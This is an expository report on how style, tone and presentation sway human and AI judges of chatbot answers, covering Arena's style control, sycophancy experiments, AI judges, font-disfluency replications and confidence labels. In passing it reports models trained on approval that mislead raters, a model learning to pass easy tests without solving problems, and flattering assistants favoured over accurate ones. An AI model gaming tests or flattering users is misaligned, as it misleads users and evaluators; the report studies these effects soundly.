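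People who collect preferences need to give both raters and reward models the source material, because a judge who can't see the evidence can reward only plausibility. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Evaluators can try to estimate how much style affected the votes they have collected and subtract that effect. Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, does this with a method called style control. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that ran the site, explains how it adjusted the models' ranking.

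The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of paired contests into strengths. Each AI model gets one number for its strength, and the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their numbers. Style control adds the differences in style:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d)

d = strength of A − strength of B + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headings + 0.019 × bold text

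Each style term is the difference between the two answers divided by their total. For length, that is (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B). Dividing by the total makes 20 extra words matter more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one. LMSYS then rescales these differences so that the four weights are comparable, and finds the strengths and weights that best predict the votes.

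Suppose A is weaker than B by 0.2, but its answers are longer and more heavily formatted, so after rescaling it is one unit ahead on each style feature.

| | Strength difference | Style difference | d | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes as cast | −0.2 | +0.323 | +0.123 | 53% |
| With equal style | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 45% |

A would rank above B in an ordinary ranking but below it in a style-controlled one. Most of the change comes from length. If the two models were equally strong, A's extra length alone would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while its lists, headings and bold text together would raise it only to 52%.

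Formatting looked more important when LMSYS left length out of the calculation. The weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. An evaluator who adjusts for formatting alone may therefore be adjusting partly for length.

Controlling for all four features changed some models' rankings substantially. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

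Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry model, partly because it can include extra features that control for style, according to Arena's *FAQ*. But in August 2025 the company went back to ranking web-search models without style control by default, because style affected those votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

In May 2026, Arena added two more corrections. Some votes now came from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. In these comparisons, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Neither bias is about style, but the same kind of formula can correct for both.

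### What the adjustment gets wrong

Style control can remove credit for real quality. If users prefer longer answers because they show useful steps in a calculation, the formula will attribute part of that preference to length and lower the score of the model that wrote them. LMSYS gives a similar example and warns that its analysis is observational, since nobody assigned answer lengths at random.

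Adjusting scores for style doesn't correct for voters' factual mistakes. Suppose one model calculates savings totals correctly 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, with answers of the same length and layout. If voters can't tell a right total from a wrong one, the two models will tie both before and after the adjustment.

The formula also corrects only for features that someone has thought to include. Arena later extended it to cover emoji and tone, using an AI model to classify how positive each answer sounded. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After this change, rankings shifted again, and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell.

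In April 2025, the site said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer who knows which features a leaderboard corrects for can look for others that still win votes.

### Approval and accuracy

An AI's agreement with the user is harder to correct for than length or emoji. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four different setups and compared how accurate and how well liked each was. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. Two were told to flatter users, either mildly or strongly, and the fourth had no special instructions.

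To test accuracy, the researchers asked each assistant factual questions and then repeatedly challenged its answers. The accuracy-first assistant ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the one without instructions and 8.7% for the strong flatterer. On ordinary exam questions without these challenges, all four scored between 53% and 54.3%, so the instructions had not changed their underlying ability to answer correctly.

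Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the assistants. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first assistant lower than the one without instructions for satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). They also found it less respectful than any of the others. Adding more flattery than the model's usual level did not reliably improve ratings, perhaps because the assistant without instructions already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time in separate tests.

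The policy questions had no correct answer, so these participants did not choose false answers over true ones. The researchers measured accuracy in a separate test that did not involve the participants. That test favours assistants that stick to their answers, because the challenges supported incorrect or alternative views. The instructions changed the assistant's warmth and tone as well as its agreement, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

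In another experiment, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on two of their own emails. The final emails were about equally good whichever assistant people used. An evaluator who collected only satisfaction ratings could reasonably have rejected the accuracy-first assistant, even though it was the most reliable under pressure and its feedback was just as useful.

### Grading correctness directly

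Most of these problems arise because a single vote has to cover everything the rater cares about. Evaluators can instead score correctness and style separately, so that a well-written wrong answer can get full marks for writing and none for accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that tone still affects the correctness score when the same hurried person gives both, so separate scores alone are not enough. They suggest using trained raters with precise instructions and examples. Having different people judge correctness and style should also help.

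The order of the questions also matters. In the same study, people who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall ratings that matched those errors more closely than other people's ratings did. If an evaluation needs an overall score, raters should check for errors first.

Showing raters a plain-text version of each answer is easy and removes the influence of headings and bold type. But it would probably change few votes, judging by the small formatting weights on Chatbot Arena, and it leaves length and tone unchanged. It is also unsuitable when layout is part of the task, such as when a user asks for a table.

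Raters can check an AI answer against a reference answer. If the reference is $13,489, they can mark an answer of $13,000 wrong however well it is laid out. This works best for questions with one settled answer, and someone has to make sure the reference is right. In the first experiment by Hosking's team, crowd workers marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written reference texts, a higher rate than for any of the four AI models.

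Evaluators can grade computer programs by running tests, whose results don't depend on how the code looks or what the model claims about it. But the tests have to be thorough. Wen and colleagues judged correctness with an average of 34 tests per problem, and their model learned to pass the two easiest tests without solving more problems. Evaluators should keep some tests out of training so that a model can't learn to pass them without solving the problem.

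Automatic checks can also measure the wrong thing. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked AI agents partly by what happens during their work, such as whether their commands fail. Its first rules for spotting failed commands sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures. The rules also scored agents on how quickly they recovered from errors, so an agent that made none got no credit. Arena replaced the rules in October.

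Many useful answers, such as advice on a contract or a summary of a long report, can't be checked against tests or a settled reference. For these, an evaluator can pick out the claims that matter most and give raters the sources and enough time to check each one. This takes more work than collecting votes, but even a few hundred carefully checked answers can show whether the models that get the most votes are also the most accurate.

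### AI judges

Evaluators increasingly use AI models as judges because the models cost much less than human raters. These models are trained on human writing and often on human ratings, so they can develop the same bias toward style.

Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found a bias in their ratings of answers with factual errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and more concrete measures of whether models behave as intended. AI judges could therefore come to prefer a model more often without it improving on those measures.

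Both studies used older models as judges. Current models have far more factual knowledge and should catch more errors, but style may still affect their grades when they can't tell whether an answer is correct. An evaluator can test this by giving the judge right and wrong answers in both polished and plain versions, as in the crossed design. If the judge accepts more wrong answers when they are polished, it needs a reference answer or different instructions.

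AI judges can also favour an answer because of its position. When Naveed and Fain used an AI judge to compare pairs of feedback, they ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. An evaluator who does the same can treat a pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order.

Using the same AI judge to supply rewards during training and to grade the finished model is risky. Training will push the model toward whatever the judge overrates, and the judge will then score the result as an improvement. The final grade should come from something not used in training, such as separate tests or answers that people have checked against sources.

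## Whether rougher presentation makes readers catch more errors

If readers check polished text less because it is easy to read, making it harder to read might make them check it more. Psychologists call the feeling that a text is hard to read "disfluency", and a 2007 experiment seemed to show that small grey type was enough to improve people's reasoning. *The study that just won't die* (Collins, 2025) quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article that has since applied the idea to AI, suggesting that a transcription tool could show words in a harder-to-read font so that people find and correct more errors.

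Rougher presentation helps only if it makes readers check more and the extra checking finds errors they would otherwise have missed. Suppose a saver receives a tidy but wrong total of $13,000 in pale grey italics. They may well read it more slowly, but that helps only if they redo the sum, and nothing about the type suggests that the answer left out monthly compounding.

### Trick questions in small grey type

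In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Half the students read the problems in black 12-point type and solved 1.90 of the three on average. The other half read them in pale grey 10-point italics and solved 2.45, a large difference (d = 0.71). Alter's team proposed that students who read the grey italics mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

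Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled this experiment with 16 replications, three by another team and 13 of their own. The row for the 15 smaller replications shows the average of their published results.

| | People | Problems solved, normal font | Problems solved, hard font |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 40 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
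| One large online replication | 5,191 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Fifteen smaller replications | 2,136 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| All 17 experiments | 7,367 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

The 95% confidence interval for the pooled effect runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved per person to 0.05 more. Even the top of that range would mean only one extra correct answer for every 20 people.

The original result came almost entirely from one of the three problems, which asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font solved it, compared with 16 of the 20 with the hard font. On the bat-and-ball problem, the hard-font group did slightly worse. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved the widget problem. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if half of the normal-font group had solved it too, the difference between the fonts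 would have been small enough to attribute to chance (p = 0.36). They blame an unlucky comparison group, but probably both groups were unusual, since they were each 30 percentage points from one half, in opposite directions. This can easily happen with 20 people in each group.

Alter's team later suggested that hard fonts help only people who are able enough to benefit from thinking longer. Meyer and colleagues found no sign of this. Yale students solved an average of 2.16 problems with the normal font and 2.09 with the hard one. In two of the experiments, the researchers told participants afterwards that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. 2,145 participants then had all three problems right, so they had the ability. Before the hint, they had averaged 2.46 with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard one. Some of them fixed a mistake after the hint, but the hard font had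 not led them to look for it.

People did find the hard font harder to read, rating its difficulty 3.7 out of 5 in the large online experiment, compared with 1.8 for the normal font. In the four experiments that measured time, they also took slightly longer with hard fonts, averaging 53 seconds instead of 50. But hard fonts didn't make people less confident in their answers or widen their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort. The extra three seconds may just be the time it takes to make out the letters.

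Another experiment in the 2007 paper, on logic puzzles, also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online record of replications, gives the result from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published experiments. The effect of a hard-to-read font was −0.03, compared with 0.64 in the original experiment.

Meyer and colleagues did replicate one effect, in bets on American football. People tend to bet on the favourite even when the terms of the bet offset the difference between the teams. Across 12,449 responses, a hard-to-read font reduced the share backing the favourite from 61.5% to 60.0%, but only when the question was asked in one particular way. The same shift would occur if people were answering more randomly.

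Yet the original 2007 paper is still much better known than the papers that failed to replicate it. Collins counts 1,442 citations of the original by November 2025, compared with 349 and 139 for the two main failed replications.

### Questions with a false premise

Spotting an error in an AI answer is more like noticing one wrong detail in a smooth sentence than solving a puzzle. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested this kind of noticing with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. In a second experiment, they asked what swallowed Joshua, although the story is about Jonah. The researchers warned participants that some questions might be faulty and told them to answer those with "can't say". Everyone also answered a valid question about which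 country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives.

| | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the Moses question was faulty | 1 of 17 | 6 of 15 |
| Named Switzerland, same participants | 15 of 17 | 8 of 15 |
| Noticed that the Joshua question was faulty | 7 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Named Switzerland, same participants | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Correct responses in total | 42 of 94 (45%) | 41 of 90 (46%) |

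Readers given the hard-to-read font noticed more faulty questions but did worse on the question without an error, so their total score was the same as other readers'. Song and Schwarz explain that difficulty makes people less willing to give the first answer that comes to mind, so they hold back some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

Nobody wrote "can't say" about the Swiss question, so this isn't quite a rise in false alarms. People who didn't answer it correctly named another country or said they didn't know. Someone who similarly drops a correct AI answer for a worse one of their own is still worse off.

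Only 15 people saw the Moses question in the hard font, so each one accounts for about seven percentage points of that group's result. Meyer and colleagues put the same question to 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston. In the normal font 69% answered "two", compared with 66% in the hard font, a difference that could be due to chance. They had not warned people that questions might be faulty, so the two studies don't settle whether a hard font helps readers who are already looking for mistakes. That question matters for AI output because many users have been warned that it may contain errors.

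If Song and Schwarz are right, an awkward font should also stop keeping readers alert once they notice that the font is making the text feel difficult. A company would then lose the benefit by telling users why it had chosen the font.

### Fonts for memory and proofreading

Researchers have also tested whether hard-to-read fonts improve memory. In 2011, Diemand-Yauman and colleagues reported that people remembered more of what they read in such fonts, and that high-school students whose class materials used them for a semester did better on assessments. Later results were mixed, and the average effect was close to zero in a 2018 meta-analysis of 39 experiments.

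That same year, an Australian team released Sans Forgetica, a font whose letters slant backwards and have gaps in them. In the experiment that led the team to choose it, students recalled more word pairs in Sans Forgetica than in two other hard-to-read fonts, but barely more than in an ordinary one (69% compared with 68%). In the team's second experiment, which used passages of text, the benefit was larger (57% compared with 50%).

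Taylor, Sanson and colleagues could not reproduce that benefit in four experiments with 882 people (*Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*). When word pairs appeared for a tenth of a second, people recalled 40% of those in Sans Forgetica and 51% of those in Arial. When people read passages at their own pace, they answered 74.7% of factual questions correctly after Sans Forgetica and 73.2% after Arial. Scores on questions about concepts were also nearly equal. The researchers had set five percentage points as the smallest difference that would matter, and their passage data ruled out a difference that large. *Sans Forgetica is not desirable for learning* (2020) also found no benefit for memory.

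*Is this going to be on the test* reports a partial exception. In an experiment with 231 people, Sans Forgetica improved memory, but only for those who weren't expecting a test, and a second experiment with 232 people supported this. People who expect no test may read the way a hurried person skims a chatbot's answer. But remembering a sentence is different from noticing that it is false, and readers who believe a wrong answer are worse off if they remember it.

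Proofreading is closer to checking AI output. In *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, Cushing and Bodner compared people who read silently, read aloud or read in Sans Forgetica, a hard-to-read font. Nebel (2022), in *When Revising, Read Out Loud*, describes their second experiment, where each passage had one to five grammar or word-choice mistakes that spelling and grammar checkers tend to miss. People found far more of these mistakes when reading aloud than when reading silently or in Sans Forgetica.

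Reading aloud also takes effort, and it helped participants proofread, probably because they had to pronounce every word that was actually on the page. So effort can help, depending on what the reader does with it. Participants didn't notice the benefit, and even after the task they rated silent reading and reading aloud as equally good for proofreading. Asking users whether a rough design makes them more careful would therefore be a poor way to find out.

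Heffernan, Wolfe and Kosovicheva (2025) found similar results in a small study of spelling mistakes, *The impact of font on typo detection*. Nine people searched blocks of random words for a misspelled one. A narrow font with strong contrast between thick and thin strokes slowed them down without making them more accurate overall, and it made them worse at spotting two swapped letters.

### Four kinds of roughness

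Hard fonts are only one way to make an answer look less finished, and the evidence against them doesn't automatically count against the others.

**Hard-to-see text.** Small, pale or distorted type should slow readers down and make the content feel less familiar. People with poor eyesight or dyslexia may be unable to read it at all, and it would make no difference to someone who listens to answers through screen-reading software. It also makes figures easier to misread, so a saver might mistake $13,489 for $13,439. The experiments above give little reason to expect that it would help readers catch errors, although they used puzzles, trivia, study texts and planted mistakes rather than AI answers.

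A program can turn an AI answer into plain text by removing headings, bold type and bullet points without changing a word. This should make the answer look less polished while leaving each sentence as readable as before. The main drawback is that readers lose structure such as numbered steps, which can help them spot a gap. The experiments on AI answers described above did not test formatting on its own, and Chatbot Arena's votes measure preferences, not how many errors people catch.

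Hesitant or curt wording has been tested on AI output more than other kinds of rough presentation. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, an unsure tone lowered people's confidence in answers, so making every answer hesitant would also reduce trust in the correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than others in the data from Sadi and colleagues, but if a company made its chatbot hedge everything, readers could no longer treat a hedge as a warning.

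Curt wording might reduce the misplaced trust that McVerry reported in chattier chatbots. But a short answer can leave out the reasoning that would have exposed a mistake, and readers in the small study by Friedman and colleagues did worst with the shortest answers.

**Visibly unfinished work.** An AI system could mark its output "draft" or leave a blank where a figure should go. A draft label should make readers feel that nobody has approved the work yet and that changes are welcome, just as an architect's pencil sketch invites more objections than a finished picture. The label takes almost no time to read, but for the same reason people may soon stop noticing it. It may also lower trust in accurate work, as labels saying "AI" did for true news headlines. It can cause resentment between colleagues, as notes asking the reader to verify AI output did among some Microsoft employees surveyed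 by Choudhuri and colleagues.

Leaving the total blank has a stronger effect than labelling the answer a draft, because the saver has no wrong total to copy. But the saver then has to do the calculation they wanted from the AI system, and may also get it wrong. None of the experiments described above tested draft labels or deliberate gaps in AI answers. The nearest evidence is on AI labels, which indicate who wrote a text rather than whether it is finished.

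### Roughness as information and as a prompt

When a designer applies any of the four kinds to every answer, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be rough, so roughness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help readers tell them apart. A reader who trusts an answer less because of its grey type or draft label is making the same kind of mistake as one who trusts it more because of its neat headings. The first reader will reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. A mark that appears only where the system has some reason for doubt avoids this problem.

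Rough presentation might help readers catch errors even if it isn't evidence of whether an answer is correct. It might lead a reader to redo the sum or open a source, and those checks separate right answers from wrong ones.

Rough answers could make a reader more suspicious or more diligent, and an invented example shows how these reactions differ. Suppose a check takes two minutes, catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 5% of right ones. A reader of polished answers checks one in five and accepts the unchecked ones. When the answers are rough, a suspicious reader still checks one in five but rejects a third of the unchecked answers on instinct. A diligent reader checks half of the rough answers and accepts the unchecked ones.

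| | Error detection rate | False alarm rate | Time spent checking 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished answers | 18% | 1% | 40 minutes |
| Rough answers, suspicious reader | 45% | 28% | 40 minutes |
| Rough answers, diligent reader | 45% | 2.5% | 100 minutes |

Both readers of rough answers catch the same share of errors, so a study that reported only the error detection rate would not show how they differ. The suspicious reader rejects more than a quarter of the good answers, while the diligent one rejects hardly any but takes an extra hour.

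So far there is little evidence that rougher presentation makes readers catch more errors. For that to happen, readers would have to respond to difficulty by checking the text, but in the font experiments they mostly just read more slowly. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* (Burgoyne, Saba-Sadiya and colleagues, 2022) found that students who spent longer proofreading detected more errors. But careful students may both take longer and find more, so this doesn't show that slowing someone down would help.

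The arithmetic problems were also an easy test of whether rougher presentation helps, since readers could have found the mistake with a few seconds' thought and no outside information. Many errors in AI output can only be found by doing a calculation, a search or a test run. If rougher presentation doesn't get people to reconsider the price of a ball, it is unlikely to get them to look up a court case.

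Any effect may also wear off. Reber and Unkelbach explain that people judge how easy a text feels partly by comparing it with what they expected. Someone who sees the same awkward presentation every day will therefore come to find it normal.

Hard-to-read fonts have failed to prompt readers to think, but plain text or visibly unfinished work might still help. Both change how complete an answer looks without making the letters hard to see, and a blank in a table also gives the reader something specific to do.

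### A trial that could settle it

A good trial would start with real answers from a current AI system, and experts would check each one against sources. It would extend the crossed design from two styles to five, with one polished style and one for each of the four kinds of roughness. The wrong answers should contain the system's own mistakes wherever possible, since planted ones may be easier to spot.

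The rough and polished versions must have the same content, which limits how researchers can make the rough ones. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, describe a way to make models write less like typical chatbots. They measure how a chatbot's internal activity differs on average from that of the same model before its assistant training, and remove that difference while the chatbot writes. AI-text detectors then flagged the output less often for most of the 11 models they tested. But this method produces a new text, which may make different claims, so editing finished answers by hand or stripping their formatting with a simple program would be safer.

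Researchers should randomly assign each reader to see only rough or only polished answers. Readers who saw both side by side might take the contrast as a hint about quality. Readers also need a calculator and web access, because the best argument for roughness is that it makes people use such tools. The researchers should record each verdict, the time it took and whether the reader looked anything up.

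The number of judgements depends on the size of the effect. Suppose readers catch 60% of errors in polished answers and the researchers want to detect a rise to 70%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance, called power, of finding a real one:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the positions on the bell curve that match those two standards. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so each group needs about 355 independent judgements of wrong answers. Testing all four kinds of roughness against polish creates four chances of a false result, and correcting for this with a stricter threshold raises the number to about 500 per group.

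Each group should also judge as many right answers as wrong ones, to measure false alarms. With 355 of each, the trial could detect a rise in false alarms from 20% to 30%. It would need about 800 of each to show that readers had become better at telling right from wrong, if detection rose to 70% and false alarms stayed at 20%.

These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but a careful reader will tend to do well on all of them. If each reader judges ten wrong answers and one reader's judgements have a correlation of 0.1, the 355 judgements needed per group become about 675, or 68 readers. The trial also needs dozens of different questions, so that one unusually obvious mistake can't decide the result.

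Meyer and colleagues point out that a hard-to-read font may make the least motivated participants quit, so the font looks helpful because those who remain perform better. Researchers should therefore report how many people quit in each group, and count a wrong answer as missed if the participant quit before they finished judging it.

A result of "no significant difference" would not be enough to reject the idea that rougher presentation helps readers catch errors. Researchers should decide in advance what improvement would be too small to matter, as Taylor and colleagues did. Showing that the true effect is within five percentage points of zero would take about 1,650 judgements of wrong answers per group. That is a large but realistic trial, since one online replication of the arithmetic experiment had more than 5,000 participants.

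The trial should also run for several sessions, because a company that adopts a rough style will show it to the same people every day. If readers catch more errors in the first session but not in the fifth, the style worked only because it was new.

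## Showing doubt and prompting checks in polished output

A designer can add a warning to an answer instead of making it harder to read. The saver who receives the wrong total of $13,000 learns little from a notice that AI can make mistakes, but a mark on the step that turns 6% a year into 30% over five years would point to the error. As with deliberate roughness, the aim is for readers to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

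### General warnings

Most chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. In a German experiment published in 2026, 508 people read a chat in which a chatbot gave advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Half of them first saw a disclaimer saying that the sources of the chatbot's data were unknown and that its information might be poor. The two groups rated the chatbot about equally trustworthy and its advice about equally credible. The group that saw the disclaimer rated the chatbot slightly less objective, but the difference was too small to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

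More than half of the participants (55%) failed a question that tested whether they remembered the disclaimer, so many may not have taken it in. Excluding those who failed did not change the result. The advice was also accurate, so trusting it less would have been a mistake. The experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would have helped people reading false advice.

In a second experiment, the same team showed 1,059 people similar advice and varied how it appeared. People found it more objective, trustworthy and credible when it unfolded gradually, like a live chat, than when it appeared all at once in a tidier format with headings.

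Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested whether a warning changes how accurate people judge AI answers to be. For each of 54 questions, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct answer, a version with a subtle fabrication and a version with an obvious one. For the colour of the sun seen from space, the three answers were white, pale violet and neon green. The 419 participants each rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 to 5. About half of them saw every answer with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

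| | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers but not of correct ones, so it did more than make people suspicious of all answers. Since it appeared with every answer, it probably worked by making people think harder about the content. Even with the warning, the subtle fabrications scored slightly above the middle of the scale.

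The study's conditions also made the warning more likely to work. Two-thirds of the answers were false, the fabrications were deliberate, and participants were asked to judge accuracy every time. Someone who sees the same notice every day next to mostly correct answers has much less reason to respond to it.

### Confidence labels on whole answers

A label on one answer can be more useful than a notice on every answer, but only if the label depends on how likely that answer is to be right. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults who used AI a screenshot of one chatbot exchange. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was right or wrong. Most participants also saw an indicator, such as a "high confidence" label, a percentage or icons for sources.

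On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect ones 3.63 (d = 0.16). Some of the errors were serious, such as a physics answer that multiplied force by mass instead of dividing and a medical answer that gave a starting dose five times too high.

The researchers labeled answers high or low confidence without regard to correctness, so the labels gave no evidence about whether an answer was correct. The labels still affected ratings about as much as correctness did. People who saw a confidence indicator rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62.

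The confidence labels in the experiment carried no information, so the results don't show that accurate labels would be useless. The data suggest that accurate labels might help, but only a little. The effects of correctness and confidence seemed to add together, so if every right answer had high confidence and every wrong one low, the gap in their ratings would be about 0.3 points on a five-point scale instead of 0.15.

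Participants' trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points when they then learned that its answer was right, and fell by 1.42 points when they learned it was wrong. Trust fell further after a wrong answer given with high confidence than after one given with low confidence. This gives companies a reason to prefer cautious labels, but a label that is too cautious will discourage readers from relying on good answers.

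People also disagreed about what "confidence" meant. In interviews by Warren's team, some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer. That person would see "85% confident" as a reason not to check, while someone who read it as a 15% chance of error might look the answer up.

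### Highlighting doubtful passages

A long answer can be right in most places and wrong in one, so a single label may not help the reader find the error. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing doubt. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of them wrong, and could open links or search the web. One group saw no sign of the AI's uncertainty. The others saw one of these:

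- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

Shading made people agree with the AI more often. The single score and the diagram didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also led people to search the web less and open fewer links, perhaps because they treated its scores as a substitute for checking. None of the three displays reliably made people more accurate.

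Shading may have increased agreement because people took the unshaded words as safe. But a word's probability reflects how predictable it is, not whether it is true. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence that calls Marie Curie a Polish physicist and dates her Nobel Prize to 1901 instead of 1903. Scoring each word makes "physicist" look somewhat doubtful only because other words could easily have appeared in its place. A single score for the whole sentence doesn't show which part is wrong.

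Their own method scores the uncertainty of each phrase, in this example giving "Polish physicist" 0.08 and "1901" 0.81. It learns to predict how often a model's other answers to the same question would fail to support a phrase. This works when the model gives different dates on different attempts, but if it gave 1901 every time, the wrong date would get a low uncertainty score.

Warren and colleagues review earlier experiments on highlighting, which had mixed results. In one, highlighting text according to how factual it was made answers easier to check and increased trust. In another, highlighting uncertain passages made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Programmers finished tasks faster when a tool highlighted the code they would probably need to edit. Predicting edits is closer to what a programmer needs than measuring how predictable each word was.

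### What an indicator must know

An indicator of doubt must be based on some information about whether a claim is true. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and two indicators each mark some claims as doubtful.

| | Good indicator | Weak indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims marked | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Right claims marked | 9 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
| Share of marked claims that are wrong | 44% | 14% |
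| Share of unmarked claims that are wrong | 4% | 9% |

A reader who checks the 16 claims marked by the good indicator finds seven errors, if every check works. Sixteen claims picked at random would contain one or two. A reader who checks the 21 claims marked by the weak indicator finds only three errors, barely more than chance. The weak indicator can even do harm, because a reader who used to check half of the claims at random would have found about five errors, but finds only three if they now trust every unmarked claim.

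Wording matched to a model's confidence is only as reliable as that confidence. Comparing each claim with an outside source can provide better information. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a fact-checking system whose verdicts readers can trace to the source passages that produced them. A reader who doubts a verdict can open the passage and judge for themselves, which a bare percentage doesn't allow.

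Even a very accurate indicator can't highlight something the report leaves out, and it doesn't measure how much harm a particular error would do to the reader.

### Tools for checking

Readers also need to act on their doubts. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* describes the experiment on chatty chatbots that McVerry reported. Each of the 477 participants put a ready-made question to what they thought was a new health assistant, and all received false information, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The researchers varied how conversational the chatbot was and gave some people a way to check whether evidence supported its answer. One group had to click a button to check before continuing, a second could choose whether to click, a third saw only a small warning icon, and a fourth saw neither a button nor an icon.

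The icon alone didn't reduce trust, but people who clicked a button trusted the chatbot less. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) got a less encouraging result in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a web-search button. The chatbot was wrong on half. A browser extension recorded which pages people opened. Eighty-two people consulted pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether people checked depended mostly on their habits and trust in chatbots. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference.

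| | Liao and Sundar | Yazan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | All | Half |
| Way to check | A button that showed whether evidence supported the answer | Web search and any other source |
| People who checked | Nearly half of those with a choice | 68% opened a non-AI page at least once |
| Result | People who clicked trusted the chatbot less | Opening more non-AI pages did not predict accuracy |

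The type of error probably explains much of the difference. Someone who looks for evidence that ginger beats chemotherapy will find that the claim is wrong. Yazan's team chose questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, they asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study, but many sources credit Asian elephants, which passed the test in 2006, so someone who searches for confirmation of "elephants" will find it.

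The studies also measured different things. Every answer in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, so people who distrusted everything would have looked like good judges. Yazan and colleagues measured whether people got the answers right, which is a better test, but they had no comparison group without a search button. Their results therefore show that people still accepted wrong answers when they could search, but not whether searching helped.

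In both studies, a friendly manner made wrong answers more persuasive. Yazan's warm chatbot used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" People agreed with its errors more often than with those of a neutral version, although they didn't check it any less.

People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted those tools more than usual, so the habit may be more common among people who are better at such questions.

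### Explanations for one side or both

AI can also help with the checking. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Some workers had no help, some read ten Wikipedia passages, and some read an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages. The explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

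| Share of claims judged correctly | No help | Wikipedia passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims the AI got right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
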